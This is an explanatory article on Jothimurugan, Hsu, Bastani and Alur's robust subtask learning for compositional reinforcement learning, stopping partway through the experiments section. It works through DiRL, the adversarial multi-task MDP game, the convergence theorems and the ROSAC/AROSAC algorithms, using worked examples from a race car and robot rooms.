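# Robust subtask learning for compositional generalization in reinforcement learning (Jothimurugan, Hsu, Bastani and Alur, 2023)

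## Why separately trained policies fail when chained, and what DiRL left open

Kishor Jothimurugan, Steve Hsu, Osbert Bastani and Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania presented *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. They aim to train one controller for each of a few short tasks so that the controllers still work when the tasks are chained in any order. They measure success by performance on the worst order, not the average across orders.

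An earlier version with the same abstract went to the Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, whose programme lists it as *Robust Option Learning for Adversarial Generalization*. (One index of machine-learning papers has it as *Robust Option Learning for Compositional Generalization*.)

Reinforcement learning takes a great many trials, and a new job normally means training a new controller from the start. Compositional reinforcement learning aims to avoid this by training a controller for each subtask and reusing those controllers in new combinations. For example, a robot that can already turn left, turn right and go straight ought to be able to drive any route made of those three. But controllers trained separately often fail when run one after another.

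### The race car

The paper's running example is the F1/10th, a small autonomous racing car. Its tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. Four numbers describe the car's state at each moment: two for its position relative to the current segment, one for its speed and one for its heading angle. The controller receives 1,081 distance readings from a LiDAR, a laser sensor, instead of those four numbers, and it outputs an action, which is a throttle setting and a steering setting.

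A policy is a rule that maps the current state, which the car observes through its LiDAR readings, to an action. The world in which a policy acts is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces newcomers to the standard setting, in which the learning program has the list of states and actions but not the probabilities, so it has to estimate the effects of its actions by trying them in a simulator or on the real machine.

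The goal enters as a reward, a number attached to each step. On a segment $\sigma$ the car's reward for a step that ends in state $s'$ is

$$R_\sigma = -\|s' - c_\sigma\|^2 + B \cdot \mathbb{1}(s' \in F_\sigma),$$

where $c_\sigma$ is the centre of the segment's exit region $F_\sigma$. The first term is a penalty that shrinks as the car nears the exit. The second is a fixed bonus $B$ for getting there. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, after multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus that comes a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. Discounting keeps the sum finite on a run that never ends, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones.

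Completing one segment is a subtask, a short job with its own reward function and its own set of final states. A task is a sequence of subtasks, for instance straight, right, left, sharp right, and it is the environment that fixes the sequence, not the agent. The final state in which a subtask ends is its exit state, and the next subtask begins from there. (The paper applies a change of coordinates at the boundary, because positions are relative to the segment. The LiDAR readings stay as they are.)

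An option consists of a subtask policy, the states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999. For the car, an option may start anywhere outside the exit region of its segment, and it stops when the car reaches that region. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level controller usually learns which option to run next, but on a race track the next segment determines the option.

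So the car needs five policies. Ten segments in a row allow $5^{10}$ sequences, nearly ten million. Some of the resulting tracks would cross themselves, but that still leaves too many to train on each one.

### Two ways for a chain to break

Suppose an engineer trains the five policies separately, each with the reward above and from starting positions she picks by hand, say near the middle of the entrance and pointing down the track. Every policy learns its segment, and she then chains them.

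The car may now come out of the straight faster, further to one side or at a sharper angle than in any of the starts she picked for the right turn. The right-turn policy wasn't trained from such states, and a neural network isn't guaranteed to work on inputs unlike those in its training. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that this happens with the car. The remedy is to add such states to the starting states, either by hand or by dataset aggregation, a procedure from Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell (2011). Here, that means running the current policies, adding the states in which they stop to the pool of starting states, and training again. One round is not enough, because each retrained policy has new exit states, which are starting states for the others. In *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues (2021) attribute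 the difficulty of learning skills that chain reliably to this continual change in every component of every skill during learning.

Training all five policies together on a fixed mix of tracks does not solve the problem either. A new track can change the mix of states each policy starts from, so the policies may do badly on it for the same reason.

Training on more starting states cannot fix another kind of failure, in which one policy completes its subtask in a state that makes the next subtask hard for any policy. Suppose the car finishes its segment close to a wall and facing it. It still earns the full bonus $B$, which is the same for every point in the exit region and every heading. If the car is fast enough and near enough to the wall, no steering can prevent a crash. Adding this state to the next policy's training only teaches that policy to do as well as it can from there. The problem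 is the previous policy's reward, which did not account for what came afterwards. The paper gives a similar example of a household robot that cooks well but leaves the kitchen so dirty that it can hardly clean it.

Ivanov and colleagues wrote the missing part of the reward by hand in 2021, when they trained and verified controllers for the same car. Policies trained that way carry over well to new tracks, but the approach takes a lot of expert time.

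There may also be no exit state that is good in general. A car on the left edge of the track is well placed for a right-hand bend but badly placed for a left-hand one. A designer who knows the track can fit each policy to its successor. Without that knowledge, the exit states have to be tolerable for all five possible successors. Under the 2023 paper's training method, the car learns to finish each segment facing straight ahead relative to the next one, as a compromise.

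### DiRL: one specification, one path

In 2021, Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, with Suguman Bansal, published an algorithm called DiRL that deals with part of this problem, in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*. The 2023 paper does not cite that work. (The "Jothimurugan et al., 2021" in its references is another paper, on abstract value iteration.) Jothimurugan's dissertation, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023), discusses both. He gives DiRL its own chapter, and in a survey of related research he describes the newer work as an approach to multi-task generalization that trains subtask policies so that they can be composed "in any order".

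DiRL started from a different complaint, namely that it is hard to write a reward function for a long job. The 2025 tutorial has a neat example. A robot must go from $s$ to $t$ and come back to $s$. No reward that depends only on the current state and action can express this, because the right reward at a point along the way depends on whether the robot is going out or coming back. DiRL therefore takes a logical formula in place of a reward. The formula is in SpectRL, a specification language from 2019 with four constructions:

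- *achieve b*: reach, at some point, a state where condition *b* holds;
- *φ ensuring b*: satisfy *φ*, with *b* true in every state on the way;
- *φ₁; φ₂*: satisfy *φ₁* and then *φ₂*;
- *φ₁ or φ₂*: satisfy either one.

The DiRL paper by Jothimurugan and colleagues uses the example of a robot in a building of nine rooms arranged in a square. The robot starts in the bottom-left room, $S_0$. It must reach either the top-left room, $S_1$, or the bottom-right room, $S_2$, and then go to the top-right room, $S_3$. Throughout, it must avoid an obstacle, $O$, on the left side. In SpectRL, this task is written as *((achieve S₁ or achieve S₂); achieve S₃) ensuring avoid O*.

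DiRL first turns the formula into an abstract graph. The vertices are regions of the state space, here the four corner rooms, and each edge is the subtask of getting safely from one region to another. In the formula, *achieve* gives a single edge, *or* merges the starting points of two graphs, the semicolon joins the end of one graph to the beginning of the next, and *ensuring* keeps the same vertices and edges but rules out runs that break the condition. The nine-room formula gives the edges $S_0 \to S_1$, $S_0 \to S_2$, $S_1 \to S_3$ and $S_2 \to S_3$. A run of the robot satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path through the graph from the initial vertex to a final one. The number of vertices grows no faster than the length of the formula.

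The graph comes from the formula alone, so it contains nothing about the walls of the building. In fact there is no direct way from $S_2$ to $S_3$. Information of this kind enters through the cost of an edge. For an edge $e$ that leaves region $u$, with a trained policy $\pi_e$ and a distribution $\eta_u$ of starting states in $u$, the cost is

$$c(e) = -\log P(e; \pi_e, \eta_u),$$

where $P$ is the probability that $\pi_e$ gets safely to the next region. The logarithm is there because the chance of getting through a whole path is the product of the chances on its edges. Minus the log turns the product into a sum, and the most reliable path becomes the shortest one. Finding shortest paths is a job for Dijkstra's algorithm, a textbook method that works outwards from the start and always expands the nearest vertex it has not yet dealt with.

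The policy for $S_1 \to S_3$ needs starting states inside $S_1$, but where in that room the robot will arrive is unknown before training. This is a problem for the simple plan of training a policy for every edge, estimating all the edge costs and then searching. DiRL avoids it by training during the search. It trains the policies for the edges out of a vertex only when Dijkstra's algorithm reaches that vertex. By then it has policies for a path there, so it can run them and use the states in which they arrive as the starting states for the next policy.

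In an example with invented numbers, DiRL trains policies for both edges out of $S_0$. The one to $S_1$ succeeds 90 per cent of the time (cost 0.11) and the one to $S_2$ 95 per cent (cost 0.05). $S_2$ is nearer, so the search goes there first and trains $S_2 \to S_3$. Because of the walls, that policy succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, so its cost is 3.00 and the distance of $S_3$ is 3.05. The nearest remaining vertex is $S_1$. DiRL trains $S_1 \to S_3$ from the states where the robot arrives in $S_1$, and with 80 per cent success (cost 0.22) the distance of $S_3$ falls to 0.33. $S_3$ is now the nearest vertex left, so the search ends with the path through $S_1$, whose chance of success is $e^{-0.33}$, or 72 per cent. If the policy for $S_0 \to S_2$ had succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, the search would have finished before reaching $S_2$, and DiRL would not have trained $S_2 \to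 S_3$.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that following a path of total cost $c$ satisfies the formula with probability at least $e^{-c}$, but they do not prove that DiRL finds the best path. Dijkstra's algorithm is exact when edge costs are fixed, but in DiRL the cost of an edge depends on the starting states, which depend on the path taken so far. The search is therefore a heuristic, and the 2025 tutorial states that it does not guarantee an optimal result.

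DiRL still worked well in the experiments. The main test used a sixteen-room building and five specifications of increasing length, whose graphs had 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges. All but the shortest were made up of legs. On each leg, the robot had to reach a diagonally opposite room by way of one of the two other corners while avoiding obstacles. The comparison included four algorithms that learn from specifications and one hierarchical algorithm, none of which succeeded on more than one leg. DiRL learned good policies for all five specifications, and the number of simulation steps it needed for a given success rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges.

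That proportionality is partly built in, since DiRL trains each edge policy at most once and the experimenters gave each policy the same number of episodes. But the individual policies also had to get better as the specifications got longer, which could have taken disproportionately more episodes. The longest specification needs a path of eight edges. To complete all eight with probability 0.8, the robot has to succeed on each with probability about 0.97, whereas 0.89 is enough on a path of two edges. Evidently this improvement did not take many more episodes. DiRL also learned to pick up a block with a simulated robot arm and carry it to a goal, a much harder control problem with 25 numbers in the state.

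The paper describes two limits of DiRL. First, DiRL must be able to restart the simulation from any state it has already observed, which is easy in software but often impossible on a real robot. One can instead run the policies learned so far from the beginning until the robot reaches the right region, and continue from there, but this takes extra steps and must be repeated whenever the robot fails to arrive. Second, DiRL commits to a single path, so it always heads from a given region to the same next one. In a room with two doors, the best door to take may depend on which one the robot is closer to, and DiRL cannot represent a plan that makes this choice.

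### What DiRL leaves open

DiRL removes the mismatch between training and use only along the path it returns, where each policy starts from the same distribution of states as in training. If the same policies are run in a different order, each starts from the exit states of a different predecessor, which is why the engineer's five separate policies failed.

DiRL does even less about policies that finish in a bad position. It trains each edge's policy to maximise $P(e; \pi, \eta_u)$, the chance of safely reaching the target region, and every state in that region counts the same. For example, policy A for $S_0 \to S_1$ might reach $S_1$ 99 per cent of the time but stop in a corner from which the best available policy reaches $S_3$ only 60 per cent of the time. Policy B might reach $S_1$ 97 per cent of the time and stop where the next policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The objective favours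 A, even though A succeeds over both edges in only 59 per cent of runs and B in 92 per cent.

The damage shows up later as a high cost on $S_1 \to S_3$, and the search may then choose another path, but DiRL never retrains the earlier policy. A race car has no other path because the track fixes the order of the segments.

Two things reduce this problem in practice. First, DiRL mostly trains with shaped rewards, which give partial credit for getting closer to the target. If the target is the middle of a room, these rewards draw the robot towards the centre, which may happen to be a good place to stop, though nothing in the reward refers to the next edge. Second, the user can define the target region more narrowly. In the robot-arm experiments, Jothimurugan defines the condition for being near the block so that it holds only when the gripper is wide open, aligned with the block and slightly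 above it, which is the right position for grasping. But whoever wrote that condition knew that grasping came next, so a person supplied the foresight, much as with the handmade rewards for the race car.

If the order of the subtasks is known, the problem can in principle be fixed by judging each policy by the success of everything that follows it on the path. With the race car, the order is not known during training. Any of the five segments may come after the straight, so judging how good an exit state is requires an assumption about which segment will come next. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume an adversary that always picks the segment on which the car will do worst.

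## The problem as a game against an adversary that picks the next subtask

Jothimurugan and colleagues model the problem as what they call a multi-task Markov decision process (MDP). It has the usual parts of an MDP: states $S$, actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, a distribution $\eta$ of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$. It also has a set $\Sigma$ of subtasks, one of which, $\sigma_0$, always comes first. Each subtask $\sigma$ has a reward function $R_\sigma$, a set of final states $F_\sigma$ and a jump function $T_\sigma(s' \mid s)$, which gives the probability that the next subtask starts in state $s'$ when $\sigma$ ends in state $s$.

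For the race car, the jump is the deterministic change of coordinates at the segment boundary. In other problems the jump can be random. By assumption, a jump never lands in a final state, so every subtask takes at least one step.

A task is an infinite sequence of subtasks $\tau = \sigma_0\sigma_1\sigma_2\dots$ A finite job also fits, if one pads it with dummy subtasks that pay nothing. The model attaches no probabilities to the environment's choice of task, so there is no "typical" task to train for. The worst-case objective for a set of subtask policies $\Pi$ is

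$$J(\Pi) = \inf_{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{\sigma(t)}(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\sigma(t)$ is the subtask under way at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action its policy takes in state $s_t$. The expectation averages over chance in the starting state, the dynamics and the jumps. It doesn't average over tasks. The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value over all sequences, or the limit if no single sequence attains it.

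Each policy depends only on the current state, so the right-turn policy must act the same way in a given state whichever segment comes next. $J$ is the score of the whole set of policies on the sequence where they perform worst. With a large enough completion bonus $B$, runs that complete more segments earn more, so for the car the worst sequence is roughly the track on which it gets stuck soonest.

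### The rules of the game

Nobody can try every infinite sequence. The paper instead treats the choice of subtasks as the moves of a second player, the adversary, whose aim is to minimise the agent's reward. A position in this game is a pair $(s, \sigma)$ of a state and the current subtask. There are two kinds of position:

- If $s$ is not a final state of $\sigma$, the agent moves. It picks an action, collects $R_\sigma(s,a)$, and the environment takes one step.
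- If $s$ is a final state of $\sigma$, the adversary moves. It names the next subtask $\sigma'$, and the jump then determines where $\sigma'$ starts.

The adversary's moves give no reward and have a discount factor of 1, because no time passes in the environment when the subtask changes. If they were discounted, each change of subtask would shrink all later rewards one extra time, and the totals would no longer match those in $J$.

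A policy $\pi_1$ for the agent is just the subtask policies bundled together, with $\pi_\sigma(s) = \pi_1(s,\sigma)$. If $V^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s,\sigma)$ is the expected discounted reward from a position when the adversary plays $\pi_2$, then the game value of $\pi_1$ is

$$J_G(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \eta}\left[\min_{\pi_2} V^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s,\sigma_0)\right].$$

Two-player games of this kind are usually harder to solve than MDPs. Michael Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), dealt with the general case, in which both players act at once in every state. His example is rock, paper, scissors, where an opponent can beat any fixed choice and the best policy is to play each move with probability one third. Finding these probabilities means solving a linear program built from a matrix of payoffs, with one entry for each pair of moves. In a Markov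 game, the learner has to solve one at every state, and again whenever the estimated payoffs change. Littman considered this a problem because it puts a slow computation in the innermost loop of the learning algorithm.

The mixture is necessary only because neither player knows what the other is about to do. When the players take turns, the one to move can see the position and doesn't have to guess, so some deterministic choice is at least as good as any mixture, and a maximum or minimum replaces the linear program. This still holds in the subtask game, where the agent may make a hundred moves before the adversary makes one. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) studies games in which one player may move many times in a row, and shows that deterministic policies suffice there too. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that in their own game it doesn't matter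 which side commits to its policy first.

### Why J and the game value can differ

The game isn't quite the original problem. In $J$ someone who knows the policies writes down the whole sequence before the run begins. In the game, the adversary waits to see each exit state before it picks. Theorem 3.1 states that the extra information can only hurt the agent:

$$J(\Pi(\pi_1)) \;\ge\; J_G(\pi_1) \quad \text{for every } \pi_1,$$

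where $\Pi(\pi_1)$ is the set of subtask policies contained in $\pi_1$.

The proof relies mainly on the fact that an adversary can always follow a fixed list of subtasks. It keeps a counter and names the next entry at each exit, whatever the state. An adversary that can use both the counter and the state can therefore hurt the agent at least as much as the worst list does. The definition of $J_G$ lets the adversary use only the current position, but the adversary does just as well without the counter. Against fixed agent policies, it faces an ordinary MDP with subtasks as its actions and the agent's losses as its rewards, and in such an MDP some memoryless policy does as well as the best policy with memory.

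A small example shows how far apart the two values can be. Suppose the agent's first subtask ends in exit state 1 or exit state 2, each with probability one half, because its last step is random. The next subtask is either left or right. The continuation value, which is the expected discounted reward from the exit state onwards, is as follows.

| | left comes next | right comes next |
|---|---|---|
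| exit state 1 | 0 | 10 |
| exit state 2 | 10 | 0 |

A list must say "left" or "right" before anyone knows the exit state. Either way the agent gets 0 half the time and 10 half the time, so the worst list still gives it 5 on average. The adversary in the game sees the exit state, picks left in state 1 and right in state 2, and holds the agent to 0. (These values are as of the exit. Discounting the steps before it would shrink both in proportion.)

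If the agent also has a second policy that always ends, equally quickly, in an exit state worth 3 whichever subtask follows, that policy scores 3 under both $J$ and $J_G$. The first policy is better under $J$, scoring 5 to the second's 3, but worse under $J_G$, where it scores 0. The policy that is optimal in the game therefore need not be optimal for $J$, and its shortfall in $J$ has no general bound, because the 10 in the example could be any number.

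The timing of the chance event matters. In the example, the adversary picks after the coin has landed, because the randomness is in the step that leads to the exit. If instead the agent always reached the same exit state and the *jump* led to one of two starting states at random, the adversary would have to pick before the coin landed, and the game value would be 5 as well.

The literature on robust MDPs, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set, makes the same distinction. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sorts adversaries by whether they choose before seeing the state, after seeing the state but before the action, or after seeing both. Iyengar (2005), as quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), compares an adversary that must fix the transition probabilities once with one that may change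 them at every visit to a state. The value against the second adversary is a lower bound on the value against the first, as in Theorem 3.1. But Iyengar finds that the two values are equal for any policy that depends only on the current state, which is the only kind the subtask problem allows. The subtask problem differs because Iyengar's first adversary can still fix a different behaviour for each state, while an adversary that commits to a list of subtasks must use the same second subtask whichever exit state the first one ends in.

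The gap is also zero in the subtask problem if there is one starting state, the policies are deterministic and the environment, including its jumps, is deterministic too. The adversary can then predict every exit state, so it gains nothing from observing them and can list its choices along the one possible run in advance. If the dynamics are random, the right measure depends on the application. A race track is fixed before the race and doesn't change in response to how the car leaves each bend, so $J$ is the natural objective there. For a robot that takes its next order from a person who can see its state, $J_G$ is more accurate if one wants a guarantee.

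Jothimurugan and colleagues optimise $J_G$ in both cases. They present it as a lower bound, because policies with a high game value are guaranteed to do at least as well on every fixed task. The game is also much easier to compute with. Under a fixed list, the worst next subtask depends on how likely each exit state is, and therefore on everything that happened before. In the game, each exit state has its own worst next subtask, regardless of how the agent got there, so the game can be solved backwards one state at a time.

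### Choosing an exit by its worst successor

That solution uses a table $V$ with one number for each position where the agent moves, an estimate of the reward still to come. At an exit state $s$ of subtask $\sigma$, the estimate comes from the successor that is worst according to the table:

$$\overline{V}(s,\sigma) = \min_{\sigma' \in \Sigma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_\sigma(\cdot \mid s)}\big[V(s',\sigma')\big].$$

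In every other position, $\overline{V}$ is simply $V$. The average over jumps stands inside the minimum because the adversary names the subtask before the jump happens. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{F}$, the rule that turns one table of estimates into the next, is then

$$\mathcal{F}(V)(s,\sigma) = \max_{a \in A}\left\{ R_\sigma(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \overline{V}(s',\sigma) \right\}.$$

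Apart from the minimum inside $\overline{V}$, this is the standard operator for a single agent.

For an example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, let there be no rewards along the way, and hold the continuation values fixed. The agent can leave its subtask by exit $p$, one step away, or exit $q$, two steps away. Exit $p$ is worth 10 if left follows and 2 if right follows. Exit $q$ is worth 7 if left follows and 6 if right follows. Discounted back to the start, by 0.9 for $p$ and by $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for $q$, the values are:

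| | left follows | right follows | average | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exit $p$ | 9.00 | 1.80 | 5.40 | 1.80 |
| exit $q$ | 5.67 | 4.86 | 5.27 | 4.86 |

A policy trained only to finish its subtask as fast as possible takes $p$. A policy trained on the average of the two successors also takes $p$, by a small margin. The worst-case learner takes $q$. Applying the operator backwards gives the position one step short of $q$ the value $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. The value of the start is then the larger of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, for heading to $p$, and $0.9 \times 5.4 = 4.86$, for heading to $q$.

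The table also shows that the worst-case learner's caution leaves it with 5.67 instead of a possible 9 if left follows. The average-case learner's choice depends on the assumed mix of tasks, and it would switch to $q$ if left came up less than about 48 per cent of the time. The worst-case learner needs no such assumption, but it also cannot make use of knowing that right rarely follows.

### Exact methods when states and actions are finite

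The example took its continuation values as given. In a real problem, they depend on how well the agent performs the later subtasks, and the values of those subtasks depend on the continuation values at their own exits. Value iteration handles this circularity by starting from any table $V$ and applying $\mathcal{F}$ repeatedly.

According to Theorem 3.3, this always converges to the optimal values $V^*$, because $\mathcal{F}$ is a contraction. If two tables differ by at most $d$ in any entry, then averaging over jumps or next states, minimizing over subtasks and maximizing over actions cannot increase the largest difference. The only other operation is multiplication by $\gamma$, so after one application the tables differ by at most $\gamma d$. Since $\mathcal{F}$ leaves only $V^*$ unchanged, each round multiplies the estimate's largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and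 an initial error of 10, the error is below 0.1 after 44 rounds. The argument relies on the assumption that jumps never land in a final state. Without it, the adversary could make several moves in a row with no agent step in between, and those moves would not shrink the difference because they are not discounted.

Theorem 3.2 gives a way to derive policies from the values. If the agent takes an action that attains the maximum in $\mathcal{F}(V^*)$ in each position, the resulting policy maximises $J_G$. When computed exactly, this policy is optimal from every position, so it does not fail because a starting state is unfamiliar. The continuation values also account for what comes after each exit.

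Ordinary value iteration updates all the subtasks together, looking one step ahead in each round. The paper's asynchronous version instead uses the current table $V$ to build a separate MDP for each subtask $\sigma$. Each MDP behaves like the original environment until the agent reaches an exit state $s$, where the episode ends with a final reward of $\overline{V}(s,\sigma)$, the continuation value under the worst successor. Solving this MDP is a standard single-agent problem with no adversary. The subtasks affect one another only through $V$, so separate processors can solve their MDPs at the same time. The solutions form the new table, which determines the final rewards for the next round.

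In the example, the MDP for the current subtask would have a final reward of 2 at $p$ and 6 at $q$, so its solution is to go to $q$. Suppose the next round finds a better way to turn right from $p$, which raises the reward there from 2 to 5.8. That reward is worth 5.22 at the start, so the solution changes to going to $p$, a correction that DiRL does not make.

These rounds also converge to $V^*$ from any starting table (Theorem 3.4). The proof bounds the table between two others, one above $V^*$ by a constant everywhere and one below it by the same constant. Starting from either of these, each asynchronous round moves the table towards $V^*$ without overshooting, and after $n$ rounds it is at least as close as $n$ rounds of ordinary value iteration would have brought it. Each round takes more computation than a round of ordinary value iteration, because it fully solves one MDP per subtask.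 The method still converges if it runs only $m$ steps of value iteration in each subtask's MDP before exchanging values, for any fixed $m$ of at least 1 (Theorem 3.5). With $m = 1$ the method is ordinary value iteration. A larger $m$ means more computation between exchanges, which suits machines that communicate slowly.

Both methods need the transition probabilities $P$, which a reinforcement learner doesn't have. For this case the paper gives Robust Option Q-learning, an adaptation of Q-learning, the classic method for estimating the value of actions from experience. It keeps a table $Q(s,\sigma,a)$ of the reward to expect from taking action $a$ in position $(s,\sigma)$ and playing optimally afterwards. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, it changes one entry:

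$$Q(s,\sigma,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,\sigma,a) + \alpha\left(R_\sigma(s,a) + \gamma\,\overline{V_Q}(s',\sigma)\right).$$

Here $V_Q(s,\sigma)$ is the largest entry for that position, the bar again means that exits take the value of their worst successor, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the entry. If the entry for the step to exit $p$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new entry is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 3.4$. The rule doesn't use the adversary's actual choice, because it computes the worst successor from the table. During training, the next subtask can therefore come from any source, as long as every entry continues to be updated. Littman's algorithm for simultaneous moves needs a separate entry for every action of the opponent, which this rule avoids.

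Theorem 4.1 shows that the table converges to the optimal one with probability 1 if, for every entry, the learning rates add up to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The first condition requires the learner to update each entry infinitely often, so that it can recover from any starting value. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. A rate of $1/n$ at the $n$-th update satisfies both.

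The theorem assumes that the learner knows the jump probabilities $T$, though not $P$. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider this normal, since the jump is often just a change of coordinates inside the controller, and they believe the algorithm would extend easily to unknown jumps. Sampling one jump and taking the minimum at the resulting state would give the wrong value, however. In the earlier example with the coin toss moved into the jump, the correct value of the exit is 5, because both successor subtasks are worth 5 on average. The sampled minimum is always 0, because one of the successors is worth 0 in each state. A learner could instead store values for the adversary's moves too, and average over jumps before taking the minimum. The Q-learning method of Anderson and colleagues stores values for both players and needs no transition probabilities, so it seems reasonable to expect an easy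 extension.

These guarantees all hold only in the limit. Anderson and colleagues show that if Q-learning for a turn-taking game stops after exploring only part of the state space, the policy can do much worse against a good opponent than its table indicates. A race car has far too many states to explore fully. Even with only fifty cells for each of its four state variables, ten throttle settings, ten steering settings and five subtasks, the table would have about three billion entries. The paper's practical algorithms, ROSAC and AROSAC, therefore use neural networks instead of a table.

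## The neural-network algorithms and the experiments

ROSAC and AROSAC both build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). SAC trains a policy network alongside a value network that estimates how much reward each action will bring. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward. It also stores past steps in a replay buffer so it can learn from each one many times.

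### ROSAC

Robust Option Soft Actor-Critic (ROSAC) gives each subtask its own policy network and value network $Q_\sigma$. It computes training targets from a copy of each value network, which moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the original at every update so that the targets change gradually. Counting the copies, ROSAC uses fifteen networks for the car.

Training alternates between collecting steps and updating the networks. An episode begins in an ordinary starting state with the initial subtask, and that subtask's policy acts until it reaches an exit. ROSAC then applies the jump. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, it next picks the subtask with the lowest estimated value from the resulting state, and otherwise it picks one at random.

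ROSAC stores every step in one shared replay buffer as a triple $(s, a, s')$, without a reward or a subtask label. It has access to all the reward functions, so it can later compute a step's reward under any subtask. A step that a robot took toward the left exit of a room can therefore also help train the networks for the right exit.

To update, ROSAC draws a batch from the buffer and, for each subtask $\sigma$, moves $Q_\sigma(s,a)$ towards the target

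$$y_\sigma = R_\sigma(s,a) + \gamma\,\tilde V(s',\sigma).$$

If $s'$ is not a final state, $\tilde V(s',\sigma)$ is the estimated value of an action that the policy might take there, plus the bonus for variety. If $s'$ is an exit state and the jump from it leads to $s''$, then

$$\tilde V(s',\sigma) = \min_{\sigma'} \tilde V(s'',\sigma').$$

This is the Bellman operator from the finite case, with networks replacing the table. ROSAC then adjusts each policy towards the actions to which its value network assigns the highest values.

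Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot leaves a room by the left half of the exit, the step earns 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The networks estimate the value of the next room as 30 if the robot must go left, 28 if it must go up and 12 if it must go right, where a wall blocks the way. The target uses the lowest estimate, so it is $10 + 0.9 \times 12 = 20.8$. If the robot leaves by the middle instead, the three estimates are 26, 29 and 25, and the target is 32.5. The policy therefore learns to leave by the middle. A method that ignores rewards after the exit gives both steps a target of 10, so its policy does not learn to favor either one.

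ROSAC samples one jump before taking the minimum. This shortcut undervalues exits when jumps are random, but it makes no difference in either test environment because the jump is fixed in both.

ROSAC trains no network for the adversary, since the value networks determine which next subtask is worst. Jothimurugan and colleagues add that one can limit the adversary to realistic choices, such as segments that keep the track from crossing itself, by choosing the next subtask from a permitted subset. They describe this restriction only for choosing subtasks during an episode. Taken literally, it changes which sequences of subtasks the agent practises, but the target still takes the minimum over all subtasks. The policies would therefore still prepare for impossible next subtasks unless one restricted that minimum as well. Whether a track crosses itself depends on all the segments so far, so a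 rule that uses only the current segment can prevent crossings only approximately.

### AROSAC

Asynchronous Robust Option Soft Actor-Critic (AROSAC) trains the subtasks in parallel. At the start of each round, it freezes the current networks and uses them to estimate values. Each subtask then has its own MDP, as in asynchronous value iteration. The final reward in this MDP is the lowest frozen value estimate among the possible next subtasks. AROSAC runs ordinary SAC on each MDP, with a separate replay buffer for each subtask. In the experiments, a round lasted 10,000 steps per subtask.

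Each policy trains alone instead of continuing from where another left off, so AROSAC has to supply its starting states. It uses dataset aggregation to collect exit states (after the jump) in a single pool, from which every subtask draws its starting states in the next round. The policy for the right turn therefore trains from the exit states of all five segments, including its own, and the adversary could make a right turn follow any of them. AROSAC never removes states from the pool, so the pool still contains exit states from poor early policies.

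Dataset aggregation (DAgger) comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. The learner's mistakes can take it into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's states, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, that could mean a mistake at every step instead of one in the whole run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) to address this problem. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on all the data so far. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could easily recover from the learner's mistakes.

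AROSAC collects states as DAgger does, but it has no expert. Each policy finds good actions by trial and error, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply.

Like DiRL, AROSAC needs a simulator that can restart from any stored state. ROSAC doesn't need this because its episodes start in an ordinary initial state and continue through one subtask after another.

The convergence theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and they do not extend to either algorithm. Updating a table changes one entry, but updating a network changes its estimates for many states, so correcting the estimate for one state can make others worse. The argument that errors shrink every round therefore no longer applies. The same limitation applies to SAC, since Haarnoja and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version that can be carried out exactly only with a table.

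The theorems also assume that a policy has the full state, but the car's policies receive only LiDAR readings. A single scan contains distances to the walls but not the car's speed. Safety proofs for trained car controllers need separate methods, which Jothimurugan covers in his dissertation.

### The two environments and the tests

In the Rooms environment, a robot moves through a series of identical rooms that contain L-shaped walls. Its state is its position, and its action is a speed and a heading. Each room has exits on the left, right and top, and reaching a given exit is a subtask. Whichever exit the robot takes, it enters the next room from the bottom. A task is a list of directions, such as left, right, up, right. The movement is simple, but the walls make some exits hard to reach from some parts of the entrance.

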